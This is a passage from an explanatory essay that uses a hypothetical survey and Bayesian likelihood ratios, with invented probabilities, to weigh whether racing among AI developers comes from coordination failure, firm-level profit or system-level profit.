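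Removing the option to convert is also hard, because a charter can bind the laboratory but not its researchers. They can build a reputation there and then join a company in return for shares. A researcher who expects to do that has a financial reason to want an impressive model soon. The laboratory could hire only people with no interest in moving, but such people would have unusual beliefs, which would confound the comparison.

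A survey like Hill and Stein's would be a cheap substitute. It could ask AI researchers how long they would test a finished model in a hypothetical scenario, randomly varying whether a rival is about to launch and whether the researcher owns shares. Suppose the average answers were as follows.

| | No rival is close | A rival is about to launch |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher owns no shares | 12 weeks | 8 weeks |
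| Researcher owns shares | 10 weeks | 5 weeks |

In this example, a rival alone cuts testing by four weeks and shares alone cut it by two. Together they cut it by seven, one more than the sum, so each makes the other's effect larger. No comparison of real laboratories has separated the effects in this way. The answers would only be statements of intent, and people may be reluctant to admit that shares would sway them.

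### Putting numbers on the evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. To update, we multiply the odds we gave the explanations beforehand by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks a coordination failure and firm-level profit are equally likely to be the main cause of the race, and companies then accept a costly common limit. If this was 60 per cent likely under the coordination-failure explanation and 20 per cent likely under the profit explanation, the likelihood ratio is 3 to 1. Because the starting odds were 1 to 1, the new odds are also 3 to 1, which is a 75 per cent probability that a coordination failure is the main cause.

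The table gives invented probabilities for four observations.

| Observation | Coordination failure | Profit, firm level | Profit, system level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier nonprofit raced | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Companies accept a costly common limit | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| A leader with no close rival still cuts testing | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| A nonprofit with secure money and no shares holds back while others race | 20% | 60% | 20% |

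The evidence of a racing nonprofit has a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 1, so it should barely change anyone's opinion. A racing nonprofit is nearly as likely under the firm-level profit explanation as under the others, because slow nonprofits rarely reach the frontier and OpenAI's leaders hoped for shares. If no one at OpenAI had hoped for shares and slow nonprofits reached the frontier more often, the probability under the profit explanation might be nearer 53 per cent, as in the earlier example of a less strict filter. The ratio would then be about 1.8 to 1 in favour of a coordination failure, which is still modest.

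If a leading developer cut testing with no rival close behind, that would favour the profit explanation by 3 to 1. An observer would have to be sure that the leader felt secure, because a company that wrongly believed a rival was catching up would also cut testing. The observer would also have to rule out that the leader was going fast because it thought the danger was small, as LeCun does.

### Why system-level profit needs its own column

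The common limit and the secure leader are each as likely under the system-level profit explanation as under the firm-level one. The two nonprofit observations are each as likely under the system-level explanation as under the coordination-failure explanation, because a laboratory without owners still has to buy chips and hire people in an economy run on private capital. Of these observations, only the cautious nonprofit clearly separates the two profit explanations.

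Observing a cautious nonprofit favours the firm-level version over coordination failure by 3 to 1, but doesn't favour the system-level version at all. Combining the two versions in a single column for profit would let people credit one with evidence for the other. The observation's average probability under "profit" would be 40 per cent, against 20 per cent under coordination failure, which would look like 2 to 1 support for blaming capitalism as a whole. Yet the observation suggests that changing who owns the laboratories would help, whereas someone who blames the whole economy would expect that to achieve little.

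We start by giving each of the three explanations a probability of one third. If companies then accept a costly common limit, the probability of the coordination failure explanation rises to 60 per cent and each profit explanation falls to 20 per cent. If a securely funded nonprofit later holds back while others race, coordination failure and firm-level profit become equally likely, at about 43 per cent each, and system-level profit falls to 14 per cent.

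Someone who thinks that profit and rivalry contribute equally would need another column. The calculation also treats the observations as independent, which public statements rarely are. Suppose one company head's call for a slowdown has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 to 1 in favour of a coordination failure. Four independent calls would have a combined ratio of about 2.1 to 1. But Altman, Musk and Hassabis all replied to Amodei on the same day, and agreeing with him may have been easier than staying silent. Their replies therefore add little evidence beyond his essay, and the combined ratio is not much more than 1.2 to 1.
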